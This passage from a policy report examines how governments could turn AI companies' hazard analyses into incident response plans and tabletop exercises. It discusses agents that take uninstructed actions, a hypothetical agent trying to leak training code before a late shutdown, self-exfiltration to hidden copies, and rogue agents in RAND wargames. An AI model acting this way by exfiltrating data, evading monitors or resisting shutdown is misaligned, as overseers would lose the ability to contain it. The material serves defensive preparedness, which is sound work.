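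These measures can also do damage. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul (2026) advises organisations to document how each of their own AI systems fails and then build a decision tree for containing it. The tree should show what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. A government would need a similar tree for providers that serve thousands of customers, where suspending one account to stop a rogue agent might also interrupt a hospital's software.

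Containment may also involve many more companies than a planner expects. Participants at the same workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services. A useful contact list would therefore include whoever can revoke the agent's access to each service. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop also identified a need for contracts that specify vendors' responsibilities and when they must report an incident.

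No single company has the information for such a broad analysis, because a developer knows its own safeguards but not how quickly a ministry can act. The ministry, in turn, lacks detailed knowledge of the developer's safeguards. One sensible division of work would be for officials to draw the outer part of the diagram and for each company to add the points where its own controls connect to it, such as who receives alarms and who may order a shutdown. Officials would then need less of each company's internal analysis.

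### Current US guidance and plans

The most detailed US guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. The attempted leak in Mylius's example would be a control incident if the agent got around a significant control,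 and perhaps a near-miss if a safeguard stopped it in time.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an outsider hid instructions in a web page and the agent obeyed them, the agencies would not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for classifying incidents afterwards, but in the first hour responders may not know why an agent is sending out code. A plan should therefore start from what they can see, such as the outgoing code, and leave until later who instructed the agent.

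Loss scenarios have a clear place in the agencies' practices. The agencies recommend that operators adopt a control policy "laying out intended responses to defined scenarios", with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They also recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. They recommend severity scores too, but list these as an area for future work. Operators have to define the scenarios themselves, though the agencies give examples of control incidents, including unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders, and broad conditions for a shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists these conditions as unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering.

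National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agent and pausing similar ones. In LS7.3.1, this would directly solve the problem of having to overrule research leaders during an incident, although false alarms would then be more disruptive. The agencies also want operators to start or resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This would help less, because decision-makers in LS7.3.1 underestimate the damage a leak would do.

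After an incident, operators should write an after-action report and check that the strengthened controls would have caught what the agent did, for example by replaying its actions. After meeting any legal duty to report, they may voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. The agencies particularly want an explanation of the agent's unsanctioned actions. A loss scenario would contain possible explanations before an incident, but this channel is only for events that have happened.

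The agencies had help from industry. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on NIST's guide to cyber incidents and its AI centre's experience testing frontier models, and that members of a NIST consortium group commented. So some of what companies know about how agents fail may already have influenced the practices.

The practices are guidance for developers, and a government would still need a plan for its own response. They also offer little to outside organisations that an agent harms. The co-founder of a security company made this objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and estimated that about half of the disclosed incidents of 2026 had reached an outside party. The company has an interest in the problem, but the document's stated audience supports the criticism.

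NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out a roadmap. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, reports that NIST will update SP 800-61, its main incident response guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans a standing community of interest that could use tabletop exercises to identify gaps. Workshop participants suggested exercises on failures of AI agents, but the roadmap is organised by type of incident and has no deadlines. Companies could contribute loss scenarios through the new community and might influence Part B before NIST writes it.

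### Planning in China, Japan and the United Kingdom

China's national emergency plan lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 followed with a much more specific technical guide, which sets out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity, and four phases of response, from preparation to review.

Zhang and colleagues trace the ten categories to an existing national standard. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples, and says that the severity ranking takes into account how important the service and its data are and how serious the business losses are. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare measures for each category and level, set up a response team and hold drills. They should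 immediately report incidents at Level 3 or above, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

Under this guide, Mylius's incident would probably count as a data leak. That label would help a duty officer find the right procedure quickly, but the officer couldn't tell from it that the company might delay the shutdown. Zhang and colleagues also observe that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They recommend dedicated channels between developers and authorities, and regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses.

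Chinese officials have described more specific failures when a product worried them. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly in early 2026, the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand a user's instructions and delete emails or important production data. A government vulnerability database added that misleading instructions, configuration defects or a malicious takeover could lead to unauthorised operations. These warnings come close to loss scenarios because they include both causes and consequences. But officials issued them after the agent was in wide use, and companies' hazard analyses could in principle have provided the same information earlier.

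Japan's AI Safety Institute based its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) on the premise that incidents are inevitable and AI risks are hard to identify in advance. The book is mainly for organisations that use AI, though the institute expects policymakers to draw on it too. It assesses systems by how well people can observe what the AI is doing and how well they can contain it. For example, an organisation that can contain a system but not observe it may have to shut down far more than necessary because it can't find the cause.

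The institute names three scenarios: an AI agent that makes a mistake in automated planning, a model trained on mislabelled data, and an AI system that consults contaminated documents for its answers. They illustrate what better observation and control might achieve, so they are closer to teaching examples than to entries in a response plan.

LS7.3.1 shows a weakness in this way of assessing systems. The Blue Team can see the attempted leak and has a working shutdown command, so the system would be both observable and controllable, the institute's ideal category. The code still gets out because nobody gives the command in time. A planner who relied on the two criteria alone would miss this problem. The institute itself would presumably not regard the company as prepared, because it says elsewhere in the book that a prepared organisation must be able to make judgements and respond.

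In the United Kingdom, the more basic problem is legal authority. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, quotes the think tank CLTR as finding that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". TIME reported in 2025 that CLTR was concerned about disasters such as an attack on critical infrastructure or AI-enabled terrorism. If CLTR is right, a British version of the plan entry could include a call from the duty officer to the chief executive, but no next step if the chief executive refuses. More detailed scenarios wouldn't change that, though they could show ministers which powers they were missing.

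In February 2026, a centre at the Alan Turing Institute urged the UK to adopt an AI-specific crisis response strategy, as Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*. The centre was concerned that people use AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after terrorist attacks and similar events. Officials can study the aftermath of such events without access to a company's hazard analysis. Governments most need companies' help with scenarios that start inside a company.

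### Frameworks for loss of control

Researchers have written more than governments have about incidents in which an AI system acts outside human control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three plausible risk scenarios, including loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy. A government could use such a ranking to decide which scenarios to plan for first, although officials could already have found these published scenarios themselves.

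In their 2025 report, Somani and colleagues treat loss of control as a single class of incident. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that developers establish escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These recommendations would apply to nearly any scenario, but they don't specify what an escalation protocol should contain for a particular one. Loss scenarios could help determine that.

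*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a more specific framework. It covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and divides the costly ones by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons, for instance because many AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene.

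Gruetzemacher argues that accidental and adversarial incidents need different responses. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that interrupt a process and allow a quick reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Adversarial incidents call for deliberate escalation, with each step staying in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. If they lift containment too early, a hostile system may start again, for example from copies it has hidden on consumers' devices.

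The framework also has three severity classes. In Class 0, people can contain the incident without restricting more than a single data centre. Class 1 involves significant restrictions on infrastructure such as networks and computing. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, which could affect billions of people. Mylius's research agent would normally fall well short of the framework's extreme cases and would be Class 0 at most.

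Gruetzemacher names eight types of scenario, including a "cascade event", in which failures spread through loosely connected AI systems, and a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has backup infrastructure. The types come from grids that Gruetzemacher devised, which plot how entrenched the AI is against either its strategic capability or the speed and coupling of events. The grids are a reasonable way to cover a wide range of possibilities, but nobody has yet shown that real incidents would fit neatly into the eight types.

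The choice between a circuit breaker and escalation also depends on diagnosing the failure. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the framework and says the response should work even if both are poor. That seems optimistic, because a team that mistakes a hostile system for an accident might reset it too soon. Company loss scenarios could help if they described what each kind of failure looks like in the first few minutes.

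The scenarios in these plans and frameworks come from existing standards, published research, products already in use or the writers' own reasoning. None appears to come from a company's hazard analysis. Sharing would therefore give planners new material, but officials and researchers have written a good deal without it.

### Planning for scenarios or for general capabilities

Some planners would question whether governments need a catalogue of scenarios, because real incidents rarely follow a script and somebody has to take charge, order a shutdown and talk to the public whatever has happened. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that the difficulty is fundamentally institutional. Governments need to settle who decides that an incident has become an international emergency and who speaks when false messages are spreading.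 Officials can do this without knowing how a particular safeguard might fail.

There are good reasons for this view. The UK Government's *Resilience Action Plan* accepts that it is "impossible to prepare for every risk", and the drone wargame showed how much a hazard analysis can miss. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants asked for pre-agreed escalation thresholds and for channels to coordinate the government's response. Both would be useful in many crises. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, which is a reason to invest in resilience that doesn't depend on predicting the next one.

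An organisation with general incident response capabilities can still lose time if it has no plan for the specific kind of incident it faces. In May 2026, CISA learned that keys to some of its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Few organisations know more about incident response, but CISA lost time at the start because it had no playbook for incidents involving the cloud or GitHub, the code-hosting site, and had to write one during the response. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) also reports that replacing the keys took longer than expected because CISA's systems were complex and connected to those of its partners.

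The same incident also supports the other side. Nine notification emails went unanswered before CISA knew about the problem, and the researcher's report finally reached the agency through a journalist. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined, and clear channels are a general capability that a government needs in any incident. The missing playbook also doesn't prove that CISA needed detailed loss scenarios, because a short plan for "leaked cloud keys" might have been enough, whatever had caused the leak. This is one incident, and it didn't involve AI, but it suggests that planning for types of incident is worthwhile.

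Speed is a stronger reason to plan for specific scenarios. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, so some responses will have to be automatic. A capable official can improvise in an unforeseen situation, but someone has to define in advance what triggers an automatic shutdown. This is presumably why the October practices mention defined scenarios and automated enforcement together.

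Planners can also use scenarios to check whether a general capability exists. If a ministry asks a company who can shut down its research agent, the company will truthfully answer that the Blue Team can, and a planner who only listed capabilities would probably accept that answer. With LS7.3.1, the ministry would know to ask whether the Blue Team can do it when the head of research objects.

Many scenarios share a command, so a planner can cover a large number of them by writing one entry for each command. Most of those entries would concern the company rather than the government. An entry for a late shutdown also works if the details differ from the scenario, because its deadline applies whether commercial pressure or a manager's holiday makes the team hesitate.

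This makes the plan more robust but the causal detail in a loss scenario less useful. Officials could write much of the illustrative entry knowing only the unsafe control action, which is that a shutdown might come too late. The causes mainly help them decide who should be responsible for the decision and which reassurances to distrust. A government that wants better response plans could therefore start by asking companies for a short list of emergency commands, the people who can give them, and the most likely reasons each command would fail or come late.

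## How a loss scenario could become a tabletop exercise

The plan entry built from LS7.3.1 only works if the head of security overrules the head of research and a duty officer distrusts a reassuring phone call. A tabletop exercise is a fairly inexpensive way to find out whether they would do so, and whether they know they are supposed to.

### How planners build an exercise

FEMA, the US disaster agency, maintains the federal doctrine for exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It covers any kind of emergency and is still in use. The government invited comments on the programme's documentation in a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). An older NIST guide, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), deals with computer systems but covers only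 exercises within a single organisation, so planners who want a company and two agencies in the same exercise also need HSEEP.

Under HSEEP, planners set the objectives before writing the storyline. A ministry that receives an alarming loss scenario might instead build an exercise around it without deciding what the exercise is for. Objectives should be measurable and have a time limit. In HSEEP's example, city staff have to send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. For LS7.3.1, one objective could be that the company tells the national AI agency about an attempted leak within 30 minutes of the alarm.

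The objectives determine who takes part. Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate exercises before a joint one. A tabletop exercise typically lasts two to eight hours, and planners start at least a month ahead, or three months for a complex one. The people who write the exercise normally don't play in it, because they know what will happen.

Grance and colleagues also warn against long, detailed storylines, because participants tend to pick them apart instead of working on the objectives. This counts slightly against Mylius's proposal, because a hazard analysis can produce hundreds of loss scenarios, while a tabletop exercise may need only a paragraph. But Grance and colleagues advise planners who do want detail to get help from someone who knows the plan and its procedures thoroughly. For an AI company's shutdown procedure, that person almost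 certainly works at the company.

During the exercise, a data collector takes notes while the facilitator leads the discussion. Planners can divide the story into stages. CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* (2020) divides a fictional cyberattack and car bombing into threat build-up, response and continuity of operations. If the order in which players learn things matters, planners can also write a timed list of injects, which are new pieces of information. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message and expected response. HSEEP uses the full list for exercises in which people carry out their duties, but a short version also suits a tabletop exercise.

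Evaluators decide beforehand what they will look for. Participants discuss what went well and badly as soon as the exercise ends, and the evaluators then write the after-action report. Under HSEEP, each corrective action in the report should have an owner and a deadline.

### What each kind of exercise can test

A tabletop exercise can answer only some of the questions that LS7.3.1 raises.

| Exercise | What happens | Question it could answer about LS7.3.1 |
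|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People talk through what they would do | Do the company and the agencies agree on who can order a shutdown? |
| Drill | Staff carry out a single procedure | How long does the Blue Team take to switch off a test agent? |
| Functional exercise | Staff do their jobs in real time in a simulated emergency | Does a call at 3 a.m. reach the duty officer? |
| Wargame | Teams make moves that have consequences, often against each other | What does the company do if a player acting as the agent tries to avoid the shutdown? |
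| Computer simulation | Software runs a model of a system over time | How much code could leave before the shutdown? |

The main weakness of a tabletop exercise is that players only have to say what they would do, which is easier than doing it. A security manager who says "I would call the agency" doesn't have to find the number or wait for somebody to pick up. A functional exercise would expose a wrong number, but it costs more and is wasteful if the players don't yet agree on who should make the call. HSEEP recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises. For LS7.3.1, the company and the agencies could start with a tabletop exercise, settle any disagreements, drill the shutdown, and then hold a functional exercise with a real phone call.

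Tabletop exercises also don't really teach adversarial thinking, according to the security blog Shostack + Friends. Daugherty (2026), in an article for the US Army War College, argues that wargaming, unlike writing, can test how a leader handles a thinking adversary. In a wargame, planners can script the consequences of each move in advance or decide them during play, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*. Deciding them during play would suit an incident in which the agent might respond to attempts to contain it.

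Games are a poor way to settle technical questions. In an article from INFORMS (2018), a professional society for operations research, the gaming expert McGrady says it is better to have an engineer assess a system's vulnerabilities than to use a game. The planners of an AI exercise should therefore ask engineers how quickly the agent could send out code, and give the players the answer as a fact. Otherwise the players may spend an hour arguing about it.

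### An exercise built from LS7.3.1

The following exercise is constructed for illustration. It tests the plan entry built from LS7.3.1 and uses the same fictional national AI agency, which acts as the regulator. The players are:

- **Company:** the Blue Team's leader, the head of security, the head of research and the chief executive
- **AI agency:** a duty officer and a lawyer
- **Cybersecurity agency:** a duty analyst and the manager responsible for contact with companies

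Each organisation has its own room, so players know only what their organisation would know. Exercise staff carry messages between the rooms and play everyone else, including a hosting company and a journalist. The head of research has a private instruction to get the agent's task finished unless someone with clear authority refuses.

| Minutes after the alarm | Recipient | Inject | Decision | Basis |
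|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue Team | The agent has tried to send an archive of training code to an outside address. It needs three more hours to finish an important task | Shut it down, or let it finish under closer monitoring? | Conflicting goals |
| 12 | Head of security | A second engineer has confirmed the alarm. The head of research offers to have somebody check every output, and says that a delay would cost more than a leak | Order the shutdown alone, or refer it to the chief executive? | Lack of authority; false belief in monitoring; underestimated damage |
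| 25 | Cybersecurity agency | A hosting company reports that one of its servers has received a large encrypted file from the AI company's network | Call the company, call the AI agency, or wait for more evidence? | Added |
| 40 | AI agency | A journalist asks about a leak. The company's press office has told the journalist that it has "increased monitoring" | Wait for the company to explain, or call and ask whether the agent is off? | False belief in monitoring; journalist added |
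| 70 | Everyone | Network records show that part of the code left 20 minutes after the alarm | Whom to warn, what to tell the public, and, if the agent is still running, who demands a shutdown? | Consequences; public statement added |

Evaluators could measure:

- minutes from the alarm to the decision to shut down (the plan allows 15)
- minutes from the alarm to the company's first call to government (the objective is 30)
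- minutes from the hosting company's report until both agencies know about it
- whether the duty officer asks if the agent is off before accepting any reassurance
- whether players in all three rooms name the same person when the facilitator asks who can order a shutdown

These times are on a fictional clock, so they show when people think they would act. It would be encouraging if the company notified the government within 20 minutes, but a functional exercise might well produce a longer time. The last two measures don't depend on the clock and are probably the most reliable results a tabletop exercise can give.

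Loss scenarios are difficult to turn into exercises because they describe a mistake that competent players may not make. If the Blue Team shuts the agent down in the first minute, the officials have nothing to respond to. HSEEP has contingency injects for players who fail to do what the planners expected, and this exercise needs something similar for players who do better than the scenario assumes. The simplest solution is to write a second version of the later injects, in which the code left before the alarm. Planners interested only in the government's response could instead begin after the mistake and tell the players that the night shift let the agent run.

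### What the loss scenario contributes

An exercise designer with no access to a company could have invented much of this. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-play exercises on AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge a politically explosive video. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that an organisation's AI incident response policy should address. One is when to watch a system and when to stop it, so the choice the Blue Team faces in LS7.3.1 is already public knowledge.

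LS7.3.1 adds an explanation of why sensible people would choose wrongly. Without it, a designer might write an exercise that tests only how quickly somebody presses the button. The causal factors give the head of research something plausible to say and the head of security a reason to hesitate. They also make it harder for players who don't want to face a problem to dismiss the exercise by saying "that would never happen here", because their own colleagues wrote the scenario.

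LS7.3.1 doesn't yet have that advantage, because Mylius based the analysis on a published description of a hypothetical deployment. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers, partly to make sure the diagram of controls is accurate. Until a company runs such a trial, its staff could fairly object that their shutdown procedure works differently.

A loss scenario is also useful after the exercise. Under HSEEP, evaluators are supposed to look for the root cause when someone doesn't do what the planners expected. With LS7.3.1, they would start with four candidate causes and could trace each one to a hazard and a loss. If the head of security hesitated because the shutdown would also stop an unrelated experiment, the evaluators would have found a cause to add to the company's analysis, since none of the four covers it. Mylius describes a related method, CAST,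 which uses the same kind of control diagram to investigate real accidents. Evaluators could probably adapt it for after-action reports.

The diagram could also help during the exercise. Mylius argues that control diagrams are particularly useful to people who must make decisions about an unfamiliar system, especially under time pressure. The duty officer is in that position. Planners could give officials a simple version that shows who can stop the agent but omits the reasons that person might not.

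As with the response plan, the planners still have to supply a timescale and an estimate of the harm outside the company. LS7.3.1 also doesn't include journalists, frightened customers or foreign governments, or describe how the agent would react to an attempt to stop it. The people best placed to fill these gaps mostly work outside the company, in press offices, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries.

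### A wargame built on hazard analysis

In March 2026, Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute presented a drone wargame in which two teams went through the four steps of the analysis from opposite sides. The blue team listed losses it wanted to prevent, and the red team chose losses it wanted to cause. Both arrived at the same four losses but ordered them differently, with the blue team putting loss of life first and the red team loss of sensitive information.

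The red team did not have full knowledge of the system, so it worked out what any drone of this kind must be able to do, such as planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. It then designed attacks on those functions and listed the reconnaissance it would need before each attack. The blue team's system had all five functions the red team identified.

The teams then compared each attack with the blue team's defences. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders used visual tags to identify their own side. The defenders had no protection against ambiguous signals meant to distract a drone, so that attack succeeded. The researchers concluded that only a practical test could show whether intruders could fool the drone's image recognition by wearing patterns designed for that purpose.

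Designers of AI exercises could copy this third verdict. When players disagree about whether a safeguard would hold, the facilitator can record the question for engineers to test later and let the game continue. This would deal with McGrady's objection to games without excluding technical matters altogether.

However, the wargame was a contest between plans of attack and defence. It did not rehearse a response, since nobody had to notify an authority or make decisions within a time limit. To use the format for LS7.3.1, planners would have to add officials, communications and time limits. The blue team would play the company, and the red team could play an agent trying to get code out.

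### Whether companies would steer the exercise

If a company writes the scenario, officials may practise for failures that the company already handles. This could happen even if the company acts in good faith, because companies write loss scenarios to fix the problems they describe. By the time a scenario is polished enough to share, the company may have already fixed the problem. Its players would then do well in the exercise, and the officials would be reassured. A company that wanted to make a good impression could also choose the scenarios that flatter it most.

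Even a completely open company can't share what its analysts have missed. In the drone wargame, an exercise based only on the blue team's list would have left out about half of the red team's attacks. The blue team had no reason to hide anything, so this is evidence of blind spots rather than selective sharing, but either would leave officials with an incomplete list.

The objection is weaker for the government's part of the response. A company may have fixed its shutdown procedure even though nobody has checked whether the two agencies talk to each other. In the constructed exercise, the last three injects require decisions from officials, so they would be worth running even if the company handled the first two perfectly. An exercise can also show that a fix doesn't work. For example, the head of security may be reluctant to act alone even after the company has given them the authority to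 do so.

The most effective way to reduce this bias is probably to have independent people write some of the scenarios. The red team worked out the drone system's functions, which suggests that outsiders could do this without a company's confidential documents. They could start from functions that any company with such an agent needs, such as noticing a leak and stopping the agent, and ask how each might fail. They would get some details wrong, so a company engineer should check the draft for anything impossible, but should not be able to veto a scenario merely because it is unlikely or embarrassing.

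Planners can also hide injects from the company's players, as is ordinary practice. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) is only for designated planners, who should not give it to players. The engineer who checks the draft would have to keep it secret from colleagues and stay out of the exercise. This could be awkward if the safety team is small and the engineer would also handle a real shutdown. HSEEP lets people both plan and play when resources are short, provided they don't reveal anything, but a player who knows the next inject can't respond to it realistically.

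Officials could also choose the scenarios themselves. They could ask for a company's list of unsafe control actions and check it against the four ways a command can be unsafe, which would make some omissions easy to see. Mylius lists all four for the shutdown command but develops a loss scenario only for a late shutdown. An official who noticed this could ask what might prevent a shutdown altogether. Missing causes are harder to spot because analysts have more freedom when identifying them. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) reports that his formal procedure for this step makes the results more repeatable and often reveals unknown flaws, though it takes longer to teach. If two teams using it produced similar lists, a company would find it harder to leave out an inconvenient cause unnoticed. Thomas is assessing his own procedure, so other people should test it.

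A government could combine these measures by taking some injects from the company and some from independent writers, without telling players which are which. Evaluators could then count the gaps each kind exposed. With only a few injects per exercise, the comparison would be rough at first, but over a series of exercises it would begin to show whether company scenarios prepare officials better than independently written ones.

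## What AI tabletop exercises have tested and found

Organisers of AI exercises have mostly tried to learn what governments would lack in a crisis, rather than which kind of scenario best prepares officials. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Mylius's proposal, but they give some idea of what officials would want from AI companies during an incident and whether a loss scenario could provide it.

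### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The law firm Akin Gump, in *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), calls it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector, presumably meaning the first about AI. The exercise lasted four hours, according to a short AppSec Adventures blog post, *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025). If everyone met in one room, each person had less than five minutes to speak on average.

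The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's unit for planning with companies and foreign governments, ran the exercise. CISA wanted to explore what participants could tell each other about such incidents, see how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and find weaknesses in industry and government response plans, according to its page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA has published the scenario but doesn't say on that page who wrote it.

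Participants disagreed about how much AI changes incident response. Some told Axios that a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system needs a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In *Thoughts*, notes on taking part in one of CISA's exercises, Lucas sees AI as a technique that cybersecurity, healthcare and finance will each absorb through their existing information-sharing arrangements. That is easier to believe of the incident CISA simulated, an attack on an AI system, than of one in which an agent misbehaves without any attacker.

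Lucas thought CISA had run the exercise well but objected that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve at once. A large collaborative group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and a company may view the Department of Justice differently from the Department of Defense. Lucas suspected that companies had enough channels for sharing but saw more risk than benefit in using them. Loss scenarios are a more specific kind of information, but a company that might send one trusted agency LS7.3.1, which explains why the security team hesitates, would probably not send it to 50 people, some from rival firms.

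The AI company Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco later in 2024. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook that CISA had begun after the first exercise. Participants are usually more useful when they have a document to criticize, and this is the only exercise described here in which they tested a government's written plan.

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It sets out how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, and how CISA will use it. CISA promised regular updates in its press release, but there is no obvious sign of a second edition. The JCDC, the unit responsible for the playbook, shrank soon afterwards. After a support contract lapsed in July 2025, the number of the supplier's contractors working there fell from more than 100 to 10, according to one unnamed source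 who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. By May 2026 CISA as a whole had lost roughly a third of its workforce, as Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), although the agency's acting director had told employees that it planned to hire more than 300 people.

CISA co-published the October 2026 practices for incidents that an AI agent causes, so it is still working on the subject. National Law Review calls those practices the first incident playbook for frontier AI, which is fair if the 2024 exercises and their playbook were about attacks on AI systems. Still, the episode is discouraging for anyone who wants companies to share loss scenarios, because officials need time to learn how a company's safeguards work, and a government that lets those officials go has to start again.

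### RAND's Day After AGI series

RAND has run many more exercises than CISA. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" in RAND's series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task as well as a person. The format is easy to repeat because it takes 10 to 16 people two hours, with no preparation. Participants usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. Experts brief them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, they discuss what to recommend to the president, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

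RAND's own researchers write the scenarios. Four of their after-action reports share the main title *Infinite Potential* and together cover 27 runs. The reports are on Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and Societal Warfare.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
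| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls | Fast attribution, targeted shutdowns, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme; a US company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support | Ways to check technical claims; a framework for working with companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and others race to obtain similar weapons | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
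| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Faster attribution; better coordination between federal and state officials |

Robot Insurgency is the closest of the four to the incidents Mylius had in mind. In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

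The players' recommendations depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue agent, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Because a government can't easily do both, players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These steps are part of what Gruetzemacher hoped for, a response to loss of control that would work even with poor detection, but the players still considered attribution more important.

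Company loss scenarios might have helped the players with attribution, who wanted to know whose agents these were and whether the release was accidental. Some suggested a fast-track partnership with AI labs, because most of the people who could answer those questions work there. A developer that had already written down how its agents could escape, and what traces they would leave in its records, could start by checking for those traces. Otherwise, its engineers would have to start developing theories while the National Security Council waited. These checks would cover only the developer's own agents, so finding nothing would not rule out anyone else's.

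Shutting down machines was the other recurring difficulty. In every run, players wanted to switch off vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, who operated them or what else would stop working. Some thought that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because the agents might control the software. In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noticed that it could no longer trust the telephone network, which most of these ideas relied on.

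A loss scenario about an AI developer would answer few of those questions, because the machines belong to car makers, utilities and factory owners, whose own hazard analyses would be more relevant. The storyline also starts too late to test the decisions that LS7.3.1 describes, since any late shutdown at a developer would have happened long before the players meet. Many players said that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, so officials may learn more from a smaller crisis that they could still stop.

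The results also depend on who played. The four runs had 50 players, but only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. When Smith and colleagues write that participants in all the exercises wanted something, they give the views of the mostly junior players in the third run as much weight as those of the officials in the fourth.

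The other scenarios show that the value of company information depends on the crisis. In Two Moonshots, the main fact in dispute was a company's claim to have reached AGI, and players wanted the government to be able to check it. In Viral Uplift, which had 119 participants, the top priority was biological surveillance, to which AI companies have little to contribute. Players in Societal Warfare worried that state and local officials might face an attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies. After that game, RAND still recommended that the government gain more visibility into frontier AI development and form partnerships with developers before a crisis.

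### Smaller exercises in North America

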